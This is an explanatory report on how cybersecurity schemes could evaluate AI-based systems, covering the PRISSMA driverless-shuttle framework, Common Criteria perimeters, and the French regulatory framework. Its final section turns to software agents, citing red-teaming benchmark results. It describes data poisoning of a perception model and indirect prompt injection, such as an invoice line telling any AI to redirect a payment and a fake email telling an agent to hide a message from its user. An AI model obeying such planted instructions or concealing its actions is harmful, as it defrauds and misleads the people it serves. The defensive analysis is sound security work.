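# Cybersecurity schemes for AI-based autonomous systems: perimeter, threats and security objectives

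## What a cybersecurity scheme for an AI-based system is

A cybersecurity scheme is the set of rules, roles and procedures by which evaluators examine a system's security and an authority issues the result and keeps it valid. Such schemes have existed for decades for products like smart cards, databases and operating systems. They are much less settled for AI-based systems, where an AI component performs at least one function that matters for the service.

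A driverless shuttle, for example, runs on a fixed route between a railway station and a business park. Cameras and lidar (laser ranging) feed a perception model, a machine-learning program that identifies pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings. Roadside units, small radio stations along the route, relay messages from traffic lights and the road operator. Staff in a control centre watch the traffic and can drive the vehicle remotely. Developers at another site, perhaps at another company, train the perception model and send new versions to the fleet. Fernández Llorca (2025) calls AI the likely main facilitator of high levels of driving automation, since some of the technical problems seem solvable only with advanced machine learning, and adds that it creates new uncertainties.

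If a town wants a certificate that an autonomous shuttle is secure, it would have to specify which parts the certificate covers. A laboratory could test the radio unit for months and find nothing wrong while an intruder on the developers' network altered the perception model. The town would also have to specify which attackers the shuttle must withstand, because a teenager with a jammer and an intelligence service with an insider at the supplier call for different defences. And it would need somebody other than the developer to do the checking.

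PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, appears to be the fullest published attempt to work this out for road transport. Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues catalogued the threats in the project's *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues then turned the catalogue into objectives, requirements and an evaluation plan in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. They call the whole service, with its vehicles, roadside units, control centres and supporting sites, an automated road transport system (ARTS). They add that threats will still apply to the combination even if every element passes its own evaluation.

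### How developers make a learned component

ANSSI's *Building Trust in AI Through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach* (2025), a risk analysis from the French national cybersecurity agency, defines an AI system as software that relies on a model built by statistical learning from training data. Developers build the model in a cycle. They first collect data, which for the shuttle means street recordings in which people have marked the pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match those labels well enough. The developers then deploy a copy of the trained model on the vehicle's computer, where it interprets scenes that nobody has labelled. After some months of service, they select new recordings from the road, add them to the training set, train the model again and send the update to every vehicle.

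In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. Bannour and colleagues note that developers rarely specify such rules for a perception model, for example that a person is between 0.8 and 2.2 metres tall and has at most four limbs. The training set defines the model's properties only indirectly, they add. The data therefore determine much of the behaviour that source code would otherwise determine, and anyone who can change the data can change the vehicle's behaviour without changing the code. ANSSI concludes that compromised training data mean a compromised model, and so a compromised system in production.

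Each stage of the cycle adds a vulnerability that ordinary software lacks. Someone with access to the data can plant false examples before training (poisoning). Someone at the roadside can paint or light an object so that the trained model misidentifies it (evasion). Others may try to copy the model's parameters (extraction) or use the model to recover sensitive information about its training data (inference). Each update brings these risks back because the new model is trained on newly collected data. The training site also has the usual vulnerabilities of an office network, such as passwords that can be stolen.

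In a press release for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, ANSSI judged AI-specific attacks less credible in the near future than classic ones. The agency still held that defenders can deal with the AI-specific attacks properly only if security covers the system's whole life cycle and supply chain. It also warned that the root cause of an AI error is unusually hard to find. If a shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian, the cause may be an attacker, fog or a gap in the training data, and investigators may struggle to tell which.

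### One attack carried through the chain

Evaluators break the claim "this shuttle is secure" into a sequence of seven linked parts: perimeter, assets, threat agents, threats, objectives, requirements and assurance. Poisoning of the shuttle's training data is relevant to all seven.

The *perimeter* is the boundary between what the scheme evaluates and what it takes as given. Bannour and colleagues include the developers' premises in it, and therefore the training site. Within the perimeter, evaluators examine a *target of evaluation*, which is a specific, stated version of a product or part of a product. The target's *operational environment* is everything outside it on which its security depends.

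An *asset* is data or a function that somebody must protect. Here the asset is the store of labelled street images, and it needs integrity, meaning that nobody should be able to alter an image or a label without authorisation. This asset is easy to miss. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues listed many data assets, from encryption keys to ticketing records, with the security needs of each, but their table has no row for training data or model parameters. The closest entry is the code of the system's software, including AI software, for which they require integrity. Bannour and colleagues later filled this gap by requiring confidentiality and integrity across the whole development cycle.

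A *threat agent* is the person, organisation or program that could carry out an attack. For example, it could be an annotator with write access to the image store, modest technical skill and a grudge. The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, describe threat agents by attributes such as expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, and include computer processes among them. The *threat* is the harmful action the agent performs on the asset. In this example, the annotator relabels a few thousand images of people waiting at shuttle stops as street furniture before the next training run, and the new model learns to disregard people waiting there.

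A *security objective* briefly states the intended answer without specifying the means. Bannour and colleagues' objective for AI components, which covers this case, is to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the entire development cycle. A *security requirement* is the specific measure or property that fulfils the objective. Bannour and colleagues require the mechanisms for collecting and storing training data to demonstrate confidentiality and integrity protection, for instance through integrity checks, data set reviews and regression tests, which rerun earlier tests on the new model to see whether anything has got worse. *Assurance* is both the grounds for confidence that the developers have met the requirement and the work that produces those grounds. Auditors visit the site, check it against ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and ask for proof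 of measures specifically against poisoning.

The requirement is the weakest part because it repeats the objective almost word for word. Bannour and colleagues argue that the more ways there are to fulfil an objective, the more evaluators must improvise and the harder their results are to compare. Yet they leave the choice of measures for training sites open, on the ground that many would serve. They are far more specific about replay, in which an attacker records a genuine radio message and sends it again later. They suggest checking whether the station has already received the same message and whether the timestamp and signature are valid. Two evaluators would therefore do roughly the same work when testing for replay, but might not when looking for poisoned images.

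### The security problem

If the scheme's owners had drawn the perimeter around the vehicle alone, the annotator could still do the same damage, but the evaluation would take the integrity of the training images for granted. The Common Criteria would treat that integrity as an assumption. They define the security problem in terms of threats, organisational security policies and assumptions, and describe security objectives as a concise statement of "the intended solution to the security problem".

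Policies are rules, procedures or guidelines that an operator, legislator or regulator imposes, with or without a particular attacker in mind. Some of the shuttle's policies could come from the *Implementation Guide on cybersecurity for ARTS* by STRMTG, the French state service that oversees these transport systems. The guide has no regulatory force, but a company that follows it can present this as a sign of compliance.

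Assumptions are conditions on the operational environment that evaluators accept as true without testing. Examples in the Common Criteria are that administrator consoles are in a restricted area, that users do not write down their passwords, and that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network. Because assumptions are not tested, the standard allows them only about the environment, never about the behaviour of the target itself. If an assumption turns out to be false, a certified product may fail to deliver its security functions.

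When evaluators cannot get the evidence they need to examine a third party's component, the standard treats that component as part of the environment and adds an objective for the environment that the component works as intended. On this reading, a shuttle maker that bought its perception model from a supplier unwilling to share its training records could obtain a certificate covering everything except that model. The standard partly guards against this, because evaluating the paperwork can expose assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product.

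According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022), a vendor writes a *security target* for the one product it wants certified, while a user or group of users usually develops a *protection profile*, a reusable set of requirements for a whole category of products. In either document, each objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and each of those must be addressed by at least one objective. An objective can remove a threat, reduce it or limit its effects. For example, the shuttle's developers could remove the annotator's write access altogether, have a second person review each change to make an attack less likely to succeed, or keep a clean copy of the images to limit the damage.

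Under the Common Criteria, if all the security objectives are achieved, then the security problem is solved as its writers defined it. The standard treats this definition as axiomatic. It does not cover how the writers arrive at it and only advises them to spend real effort on it. A security target can therefore be complete, consistent and fully traced, yet omit the most important attack.

### What PRISSMA was for

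PRISSMA stands for *Plateforme de Recherche et d'Investissement pour la Sûreté et la Sécurité de la Mobilité Autonome*, roughly a research and investment platform for the safety and security of autonomous mobility. The French autonomous-mobility sector proposed it, in partnership with the Ministry of Ecological and Inclusive Transition, in response to the Grand Défi, a state programme with a strand on the security, reliability and eventual certification of AI-based systems. According to Université Gustave Eiffel's web page *PRISSMA*, the partners wanted to list safety and security objectives and develop validation processes that would allow commercial deployment, to develop shared concepts that other countries could use, and to put France in a position to host one of the European testing facilities for autonomous mobility. The main use cases were shuttles, which already had an approval procedure,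 and automated robots, nicknamed droids, for which the partners would have to devise one.

PRISSMA's fifth work package covered security. The project aimed at level 4 automation, in which a vehicle drives itself without human help, but only under stated conditions called its operational design domain (ODD). Bannour and colleagues did not limit the security framework to level 4. They argue that once a driving system connects to IT networks, an attacker may be able to influence the vehicle and cause an accident, whatever its level of automation.

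On this account, an assurance framework requires three kinds of work. The first is writing proper security targets, which define the parts under evaluation, the threats, the assumptions and the environment. The second is designing evaluation activities that suit those targets. The third is setting rules on who supervises the evaluations, what qualifies an evaluator, how results stay valid over time and who owns the framework. These rules are pressing for a system that learns, because a Common Criteria certificate covers a single version of a product and takes months to obtain, and developers may replace a perception model sooner than that.

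The project adopted the Common Criteria vocabulary partly to settle what terms such as "security objectives" meant. Bannour and colleagues observe that this term can mean a list of risks to one manager and compliance with a regulation to another. The standard already defined the term and was, by their account, the only internationally recognised evaluation scheme for cybersecurity products. Its international origin also suited the project, which wanted concepts that could be used abroad. Sun and colleagues trace the standard to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged their separate criteria, and they count 31 participating countries by March 2021.

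The Common Criteria are designed to evaluate products, so they only partly suit a shuttle service, which is a changing set of companies, sites and machines. They do not cover the decision to let a product operate in its full environment, including the non-IT parts. According to the standard itself, applying them to inappropriate products can produce meaningless results. Bannour and colleagues therefore reserve detailed requirements for components such as roadside units and rely on general security audits for control centres, training sites and the service as a whole.

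The paper's template for each component has entries for interfaces, threats, threat agents and objectives, but none for assumptions, which are part of the vocabulary it borrows. This omission matters for satellite positioning. The paper describes the satellite system as outside the transport system's scope but a critical source of input, and assumptions are meant to record that kind of dependency. The template instead gives the satellite system an objective, to ensure availability and integrity. A shuttle operator can work towards that objective for the receiver on the roof, but hardly for the satellites.

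### Three senses of "transversal"

A transversal scheme applies across several things instead of one, and the term is of little use unless those things are named.

A cybersecurity scheme for an AI-based system can span multiple components. ANSSI aims to consider the wider systems that integrate AI as well as the weaknesses of individual AI components. PRISSMA also took this approach, as Université Gustave Eiffel describes the project as covering the entire chain of vehicle, infrastructure and supervision.

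"Transversal" can also mean covering the whole life cycle, from the first training image to the last update. A scheme can be transversal in this sense but narrow in the other. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity engineering standard, follows a vehicle and its parts from concept to decommissioning. But Bannour and colleagues note that it sets no requirements on the environment in which the vehicle operates, so the shuttle's control centre and roadside units mostly fall outside it.

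In the last sense, a transversal scheme is one that works across sectors, so that a hospital, a bank and a bus company could all use it. *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (2023), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is only partly transversal in this sense, because it combines a layer of general cybersecurity foundations and a layer specific to AI with a layer of practices for each sector. PRISSMA is transversal across components and, at least in its objectives, across the life cycle, but it belongs to one sector. Bannour and colleagues call their framework generic because it does not depend on a particular transport architecture, set of risks or level of automation, but its most detailed requirements concern the messages that vehicles and roadside units exchange.

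## Where the perimeter is drawn around an autonomous transport system

PRISSMA drew its perimeter around a whole transport service. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues compared published descriptions of connected vehicles and their infrastructure, then combined the recurring parts into a generic reference architecture for automated driving on open roads. A real service may lack some of these parts or divide them differently, but the architecture should approximate most designs.

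### The parts and the people

The vehicle contains a network of small computers. Some control the steering, brakes and airbags, and others control the engine or the cabin. The automated driving system is a separate block in this network. It takes input from cameras, lidar, radar, acoustic sensors, a satellite receiver, and an on-board communication unit that exchanges radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment.

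Roadside units connect the vehicle to the internet or the mobile network. They can also include connected traffic lights and sensors such as cameras. Satellite positioning systems such as GPS and Galileo supply time and position. Central stations include traffic control centres and remote control centres, and a single site may serve as both. Traffic control centres collect traffic data and maintain a model of current conditions, while staff at remote control centres can take over a vehicle. The developers' premises house the training data, the machines used to build and update the AI models, and the repository from which vehicles download the updates.

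The certificate infrastructure, or public key infrastructure (PKI), is a group of authorities that issue digital certificates to vehicles and roadside units. When a shuttle receives a radio warning of an accident ahead, it uses the sender's certificate to check that a recognised station signed the message. Bannour and colleagues describe the PKI as the technical root of trust for the system's communications.

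Cassou-Mounat and colleagues name eleven kinds of user: passengers, on-site and remote administrators who maintain the vehicle's software, drivers or operators who monitor a journey, ticket inspectors, police and emergency services, traffic managers, two kinds of certificate staff, managers of the roadside units, and AI developers. A remote administrator can change the vehicle's software configuration and modify the logs that would record the change. Bannour and colleagues later defined a separate, optional auditor role for the logs of communication stations.

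The AI developer is the only listed user who works with training data. The list omits companies that sell recordings and people who label images for developers, although both can alter what the vehicle learns.

### What needs protection

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues list data and functions separately and state up to four security needs for each. Besides integrity, these are confidentiality (only authorised people can read it), availability (it works when needed) and authenticity (it comes from the source it claims). The selection below gives the needs as they state them.

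| Asset | Type | Stated security need |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys of the certificate authorities | Data | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Certificates of those authorities | Data | Availability |
| List of revoked certificates | Data | Integrity, availability |
| Safety-sensitive messages to the vehicle, including remote-control commands | Data | Integrity, authenticity, availability |
| Sensor data | Data | Integrity |
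| Time and position | Data | Availability, integrity |
| Travel and ticketing records | Data | Confidentiality, integrity, authenticity |
| Updates to AI software or models | Function | Integrity, availability, confidentiality |
| Collection of field data for retraining | Function | Integrity |
| Traffic management | Function | Integrity |
| Remote control of the vehicle from the centre | Function | Integrity, availability |
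| Perception of the surroundings | Function | Integrity, availability |
| Automated driving | Function | Integrity |

Integrity appears in almost every row, which suits a system whose worst failures are collisions. Confidentiality appears less often, mainly for keys, personal data and AI updates. The list of data assets omits training data, but two functions at the developers' premises, model updates and field data collection, partly make up for the omission.

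Some entries are hard to reconcile. According to the list, sensor data need only integrity, yet the perception function that uses them also needs availability, and a blinded camera puts a shuttle at risk even if nobody has falsified an image. The certificates of the authorities need only availability, although a forged one would let an impostor pass as a recognised station. Bannour and colleagues corrected both points when they wrote their objectives, but an evaluator who worked from the earlier list alone would have had no reason to check the availability of sensor data or the integrity of certificates.

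### Large systems and technical components

Bannour and colleagues then sort the parts of the architecture by how thoroughly evaluators can test them. They class central stations, developers' premises and the ARTS as a whole as large systems. Such a system can contain tens or hundreds of computers with many kinds of software, and several organisations may share it. The technical components are smaller and include the communication units in vehicles and at the roadside, the certificate infrastructure and satellite positioning. AI subsystems, meaning the sensors and the learned models, form a separate group among the technical components.

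For practical reasons, laboratories test technical components directly, while auditors examine how an organisation manages the security of a large system. A roadside unit has few enough interfaces for a laboratory to test them all in a reasonable time. A traffic control centre has far too many, and its staff update and patch it daily, so it would have changed by the time a laboratory finished months of testing. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues made the same point by comparing a supervision centre with a communication unit that holds a few megabytes.

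Some parts do not fit neatly into one class. The certificate infrastructure counts as a technical component, but it has servers, administrators and officers who create keys in formal ceremonies, so it resembles a site at least as much as a product. Bannour and colleagues wrote detailed requirements for the stations that use certificates but none specifically for the authorities that issue them. A central station belongs to both classes, because auditors examine it as a site and its communication equipment must meet the same requirements as a roadside unit.

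AI subsystems are the least suited to being classed as products whose interfaces evaluators can test in a reasonable time, although Bannour and colleagues include AI in that class. The small number of interfaces is a poor guide to how much testing a perception model needs. The model may have only one input, the camera image, but that image can show any street scene, whereas a radio unit accepts messages in a standard format.

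### Why the AI model is too small a perimeter

AI was PRISSMA's main focus, but Cassou-Mounat and colleagues included other functions in their architecture to find out how threats to those functions could affect the AI. Their list of eighteen functions supports this decision. They marked nine as likely to use AI, while noting that a designer could use AI for any of them. The other nine include satellite positioning and remote control, and an attacker who tampered with either could send a vehicle the wrong way.

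The argument for a wider perimeter starts from the purpose of the evaluation. A town that buys a shuttle service wants to know whether an attacker could make the shuttle behave dangerously, and that depends on the whole service on the road. French law also sets its safety benchmark at this level. STRMTG's *The French regulatory framework for automated road transport systems* says that the overall safety of such a system for users, staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to that of comparable existing services.

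The shuttle's behaviour depends on the model's parameters, the data the model receives and what other equipment does with its output. People and machines outside the model determine much of each. Developers produce the parameters at the training site. Sensors, satellites, roadside units and central stations supply the data. The vehicle's internal network carries the output to the brakes and steering, and remote staff can intervene. STRMTG's definition of remote intervention includes deactivating the system, ordering or stopping a manoeuvre and changing the route.

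An attacker can reach many of these places without touching the model. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues place potential attackers at the roadside, on the radio link, on the internet and among the users and administrators of the stations.

Bannour and colleagues observe that security assurance can validate only what evaluators have studied. They are discussing new versions of a product, but the point applies equally to parts that nobody has examined. The town therefore cannot determine from tests of the model alone whether the shuttle is secure.

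This argument shows that somebody must account for the parts around the model, but not that the scheme must evaluate them. The scheme could, for example, assume the integrity of the training site. To justify a wide perimeter, PRISSMA also needs the premise that a scheme should not assume what its evaluators could reasonably check. This premise is plausible for the training site and the control centre, because the companies that run them take part in the service and can admit an auditor. It is much weaker for satellites.

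Another reason is that the combined system can be open to attack even when each part is secure. For example, the control centre may send only correctly signed commands and the vehicle may obey no others, but nobody has checked who in the centre can have a command signed.

*Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Mohamad, Avula and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view of a driverless forwarder, a vehicle that carries logs from the harvesting site to a landing area. Terrain can hide people from the forwarder's sensors, so the researchers are investigating whether a drone overhead could detect them. A perimeter around the forwarder alone would exclude the drone, even though the forwarder's safety would partly depend on it. The paper therefore treats the worksite as a system of systems. The worksite's perimeter would still differ from PRISSMA's, because forests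 have little connected infrastructure and the machines have to rely on communicating with each other.

### Can anyone evaluate a perimeter this wide?

A perimeter that includes offices, control rooms and fleets may be too large for anyone to evaluate. Bannour and colleagues themselves say that a Common Criteria evaluation can take years in the worst cases, and that the method does not scale well to extensive networked systems. They estimate that a complete system is several orders of magnitude larger and more complex than a single product. If the budget is fixed, a wide perimeter also leaves evaluators less time for the AI, because hours spent on a control centre's password policy cannot be spent on the perception model.

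They therefore propose varying the depth of evaluation and building the final result from smaller evaluations. The process starts with a description of the actual service's architecture and a risk analysis of it. The analysis identifies the sites and components that support either the communications for traffic management or the driving itself. Auditors certify those sites, and laboratories evaluate those components. A final audit of the whole ARTS then checks that the combination is secure, relying on the certificates instead of repeating the tests. Evaluators reuse any usable evidence from earlier evaluations, such as those for type approval.

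This makes the workload finite, but the risk analysis now strongly influences the effective perimeter. A part that it overlooks may get no evaluation of its own. Bannour and colleagues limit the danger by requiring the analysis to include every type of component for which they have written requirements. But they do not specify who carries out the analysis, and a service owner who did so would have an interest in keeping the list of components short.

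The final audit is a greater difficulty because it has to find the threats that arise only when the components are combined, which were a large part of the case for a wide perimeter. Bannour and colleagues list the aggregation of assurance from different components among the open problems of the field. For the ARTS as a whole, they prescribe an ISO 27001 audit, the same kind they use for a single site, but concede that audits alone do not give the level of assurance they want. The objective they list for the whole ARTS is that the developers' premises shall resist internet attacks, which is apparently left over from the previous entry. They therefore explain how evaluators could get through all the components, but not how they would evaluate the complete system.

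### How French law moves the boundary

Decree 2021-873 of 29 June 2021, which governs automated road transport in France, defines an ARTS more narrowly than PRISSMA does. According to STRMTG's summary, the legal term covers highly or fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, the technical installations for remote intervention or safety, and the rules for operation and maintenance.

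Under the decree, the boundary widens as a project advances. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Cadre règlementaire national relatif aux conditions d'utilisation des véhicules automatisés* (2022), a synopsis of the rules, presents the successive boundaries as nested layers. The innermost layer is the vehicle, which must already have type approval, the procedure that admits a vehicle model to the road. The technical system adds equipment and a control centre, and the complete ARTS adds a route and the rules for operation and maintenance.

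The *system under consideration* is whatever assessors are examining at a given stage, and the party responsible changes with the system. For the shuttle, a technology company would be responsible for the technical system during design. Its design file would state what the system can do and on which types of route, without naming a specific route. The town's transport authority, as organiser of the service, would then be responsible for the ARTS. It would write a preliminary safety file for the chosen route. Before opening, it would write a final file confirming that the planned installations are in place and presenting its agreements with the road managers. Once the service is running, the operator is responsible for it.

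Independent bodies approved by STRMTG give an opinion on each of these files. The opinion may be favourable, favourable with conditions or unfavourable. After the opening, one of these bodies assesses the operator's safety management every year. STRMTG itself does not examine the files or inspect the systems.

Under this arrangement, each party answers questions about matters it can know. DGITM's *Mobilité routière automatisée* (2023), a leaflet for local authorities, distinguishes the design domain, the conditions a vehicle or technical system is designed for, from the domain of use, the conditions on a given route. Once a route is chosen, the transport authority can check how easily a passer-by could open a roadside cabinet there, which the designer could not have known beforehand.

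A weakness introduced at one stage can persist into later ones. If an annotator corrupts the training images during design, the harm appears in operation, when the responsible party is an operator that may never have seen the training site. According to Bannour and colleagues, a responsible party may pass cybersecurity requirements on to suppliers and subcontractors, but not to the car manufacturer, which is subject to type-approval rules. If the perception model is part of the approved vehicle, the transport authority and the operator therefore have to rely largely on an approval procedure they took no part in.

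PRISSMA's scope is wider in several respects. It covers open roads without a predefined route and full automation without a human driver in the loop. It includes the life cycle of the vehicle, whereas the decree applies only after type approval. It provides for certifying individual products and sites, including the training site, which the ministry's layers do not mention. It also covers more kinds of harm. The approved bodies are concerned with the safety of passengers and other people along the route, while PRISSMA's assets include ticketing records.

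Some of this extra scope is limited in practice. Bannour and colleagues assume that vehicles and their components already have type approval, so they take much of the vehicle's security as given. PRISSMA also has no legal force of its own, so it can require an audit of a city's traffic control centre only if the city agrees or an authority adopts the framework.

The decree's safety files cover the road, including its layout and safety installations, whereas PRISSMA's reference architecture has no entry for it. The decree at first covered only passenger services, which left out the delivery robots among PRISSMA's use cases. The French government has since drawn up a decree for goods transport that defines the same roles of organiser, designer and operator. STRMTG's *Exigences applicables aux systèmes de gestion de la sécurité en exploitation* (2026), a guide to safety management in operation,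 applies to both kinds of service.

### Three criteria for inclusion

The PRISSMA papers and the decree suggest three criteria for deciding whether a part belongs inside the perimeter. A scheme could include what the parties to the service control, what can influence the system's decisions, or what those parties are legally responsible for. These criteria give different answers in four difficult cases.

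| Part | Do the parties control it? | Can it influence decisions? | Are they responsible for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Only the receiver | Yes | Only for the receiver |
| Outside traffic control centre | No | Yes, through its traffic data | Only for how the service uses the data |
| Bought pre-trained model | The copy, but not the original training | Yes | Yes, as part of the technical system or the vehicle |
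| Road sign | Usually not | Yes, through the camera | Mostly the road manager |

Control is the easiest criterion to apply because evaluators can demand documents and repairs only from somebody able to provide them. But it would leave out the satellites and the traffic control centre, which the shuttle relies on to decide where it is and which way to go. The criterion is also ambiguous for a bought model. The shuttle company can test, retrain or replace its copy, but it cannot go back and inspect the vendor's images before the model is trained on them.

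The influence criterion follows the path an attacker would take and covers all four cases. Satellite positioning affects more than the route, because the satellites also supply the time, and checking timestamps is one defence against replayed radio messages. But the criterion has no natural limit. If a road sign belongs in the perimeter because the camera detects it, so do the weather and every pedestrian's clothing.

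Bannour and colleagues apply the criterion of influence to some parts and not to others. They say traffic management is not yet part of an ARTS, but they bring an existing traffic control centre into the assurance framework as soon as it supplies data to one. A risk analysis then determines which requirements apply. By the same reasoning, satellite positioning would belong inside, because they call it a critical input, but they place it outside the transport system. Their architecture includes connected traffic lights as roadside equipment but omits road signs, so a traffic light could be inside the perimeter while the sign next to it is outside. Their definition of a central station also requires direct communication with vehicles, so a city traffic control centre that sent its data only to the shuttle operator's control room would supply an input without meeting the definition.

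Drawing the perimeter by legal responsibility identifies who is accountable. This works best for the bought model, because the designer remains responsible for the technical system even when a component is bought. But nobody in the service is responsible for the satellites, and the responsible party changes between design and operation even though the shuttle's exposure to attack may stay the same.

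The criteria work better together, because each can guide a different decision. Influence can determine which parts the security target must mention. Control can determine whether evaluators examine a part directly or the first component behind it that the service controls. Responsibility can determine who must produce the evidence.

For satellite positioning, the security target would state an assumption about the signal, and evaluators would test the receiver and the vehicle's ability to detect implausible positions. Bannour and colleagues already require similar checks on data from other stations, such as whether a reported position is on the road and fits the reported speed. For the traffic control centre, auditors would visit the site if the city allowed it. Otherwise, the shuttle's designers would have to treat the traffic data as untrusted and limit what it could make the vehicle do.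 For the road sign, evaluators would test the camera and the perception model with altered signs, but would not test the sign itself.

A model bought already trained remains the hardest case, and neither the reference architecture nor the component entries cover it. Bannour and colleagues require an assessment of all AI development sites. Read literally, this includes the vendor's, but a vendor with hundreds of customers may see little reason to open its premises for one shuttle line. The designer can still test its copy of the model, but the tests give only indirect evidence about the training. If the vendor refuses the assessment, the security target should state the integrity of the training as an assumption, and the town should be able to find and understand that statement before it signs the contract.

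## Where the perimeter lies when software agents choose their own tools

A shuttle service has the same parts throughout a journey, so PRISSMA could draw its architecture and evaluators could work through it part by part. The architecture of a software agent is harder to draw. A software agent is a program in which a language model (an AI model that reads and produces text) receives a goal, picks an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and picks the next action. A tool is an ordinary program that the agent can call, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or run a script.

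The systems within an agent's reach depend on the permissions it holds and the actions it chooses. A developer's diagram of an office agent that shows only the model, the mail server and the calendar could therefore be wrong within minutes. Permissions are often broader than the task requires. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's whole workspace. An attacker who influenced the agent could use that tool to reach mail and files as well.

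The agent's choices matter most when it has a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such agents, lets each model issue one command per turn. With that single tool, the model can edit files, install software and contact outside services. A component diagram would show all of this access as one arrow from the model to the command line.

Evaluators could instead list everything the agent's permissions allow. This list is a useful outer limit, but for an agent with internet access it includes much of the internet, and it grows whenever the agent finds a working password. A scheme therefore needs a more stable basis for its perimeter. The candidates are the model, the assets an attacker would have to affect, and the action at the moment the agent attempts it.

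### An agent that reads mail and pays invoices

Every Friday, a small firm's bookkeeper asks an agent to go through the mailbox and pay the invoices that are due. The agent can use the firm's credentials to read and send mail and make bank transfers. One week, an attacker sends an invoice with an extra line, written to instruct any AI that processes it to send the payment to a different account.

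This is *prompt injection*, an attack that gets a model to follow instructions the user never gave. It is *indirect* when the instructions arrive in material the agent reads during its work, such as a web page or an email. The attack works because a language model receives the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's invoice as one stream of text. NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity centre, points out that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that many defences try to add one on top.

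The attacker in this example has no access to the bank, but the agent does. A program that somebody tricks into misusing its legitimate authority is a *confused deputy*, a problem Errico traces to a 1988 description. NCSC suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", so the two ideas overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent that pays a forged invoice with a false account number is a confused deputy even if the invoice contains no instructions. If the agent can only summarise mail, an injected instruction can spoil the summary but cannot move money.

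### The model alone

The narrowest perimeter contains only the model. Evaluators give the model manipulated text and count how often it complies. Uchibeke (2026) observes in *APort Vault* that nearly all published measurements are of this kind, testing whether the model requests a harmful transfer but not whether anything would stop the transfer afterwards.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a public competition with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. Each participant could write one piece of what an agent was about to read, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent perform a specified harmful action. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent performed the action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. In one scenario, similar to the bookkeeper's,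 a user asks which emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email instructs the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that call tools, as the bookkeeper's does, and 2.5% against coding agents.

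These percentages are hard to convert into a risk for the firm. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to the firm would have neither advantage. But participants had only one turn, and many of their attempts were drafts. A stranger can also write more than once. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 messages would give a 63% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough indication because attempts in the competition were not independent, although Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts. The models date from 2025, and most of their developers have since released newer ones.

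Nguyen and colleagues report much higher attack success rates for agents with a command line, averaging 19.6% across 19 models and 40 tasks and ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% by model. Because the models tested include old and small ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and attacks counted whether or not the agent concealed them, these rates do not show that agents have become easier to attack.

Nguyen and colleagues' other results are more useful for deciding on a perimeter. A model's score on a general knowledge test was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, but models that took more steps to finish ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable. They therefore report the task, the budget and the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, alongside the model's name. On a set of cases with a high attack success rate, they also found that giving the agent stricter instructions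 cut the average rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at ordinary work. Because the rate depends so much on the wording of the instructions, certifying the model alone could not guarantee it.

The model perimeter addresses prompt injection but misses the confused deputy problem almost entirely, because testing the model does not show whether the firm has authorised it to spend fifty euros or the whole account balance.

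### The assets

At Intel, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, start from what an attacker would have to read or change. They identify eight types of AI asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
- data sets
- model parameters
- criteria for validation or monitoring
- results of validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for the model and its training

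Inputs include whatever a tool returns to the model, and outputs include the requests the model sends to its tools. A new tool therefore adds items to these existing categories without changing how the perimeter is defined. The validation criteria are less well developed. The paper's examples of them repeat its examples of inputs word for word, so an evaluator would have to find others.

Defenders record how much control an attacker could gain over each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each but do not divide availability. The most important capability for the bookkeeper is *contribute*, the ability to add data to an asset without being able to read it. The attacker has full control over his own email, which is one component of the model's input, but cannot see the rest. He can therefore contribute to the input as a whole. Because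 outputs depend on inputs, he can also influence the model's outputs, including a request to the bank.

No other proposal considered here explains the injection this precisely. An analyst using a conventional method would conclude that nobody outside the firm can alter the bookkeeper's request. The same reasoning applies to the poisoning of training data that the attacker cannot see.

The method also helps with bought components, the hardest case for the shuttle. Defenders write down what an attacker might have done to a pre-trained model before it reached them, in the same terms they use for their own weaknesses. They may then narrow that assumption by citing provenance records, the producer's reputation or the amount of outside research on the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this quantifying the assumption, but the result is a label such as "contribute" with a justification,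 rather than a number. Reputation is weak evidence that a training run was sound when nobody outside the company has inspected it. Writing the assumption down still helps, because a buyer can then dispute it.

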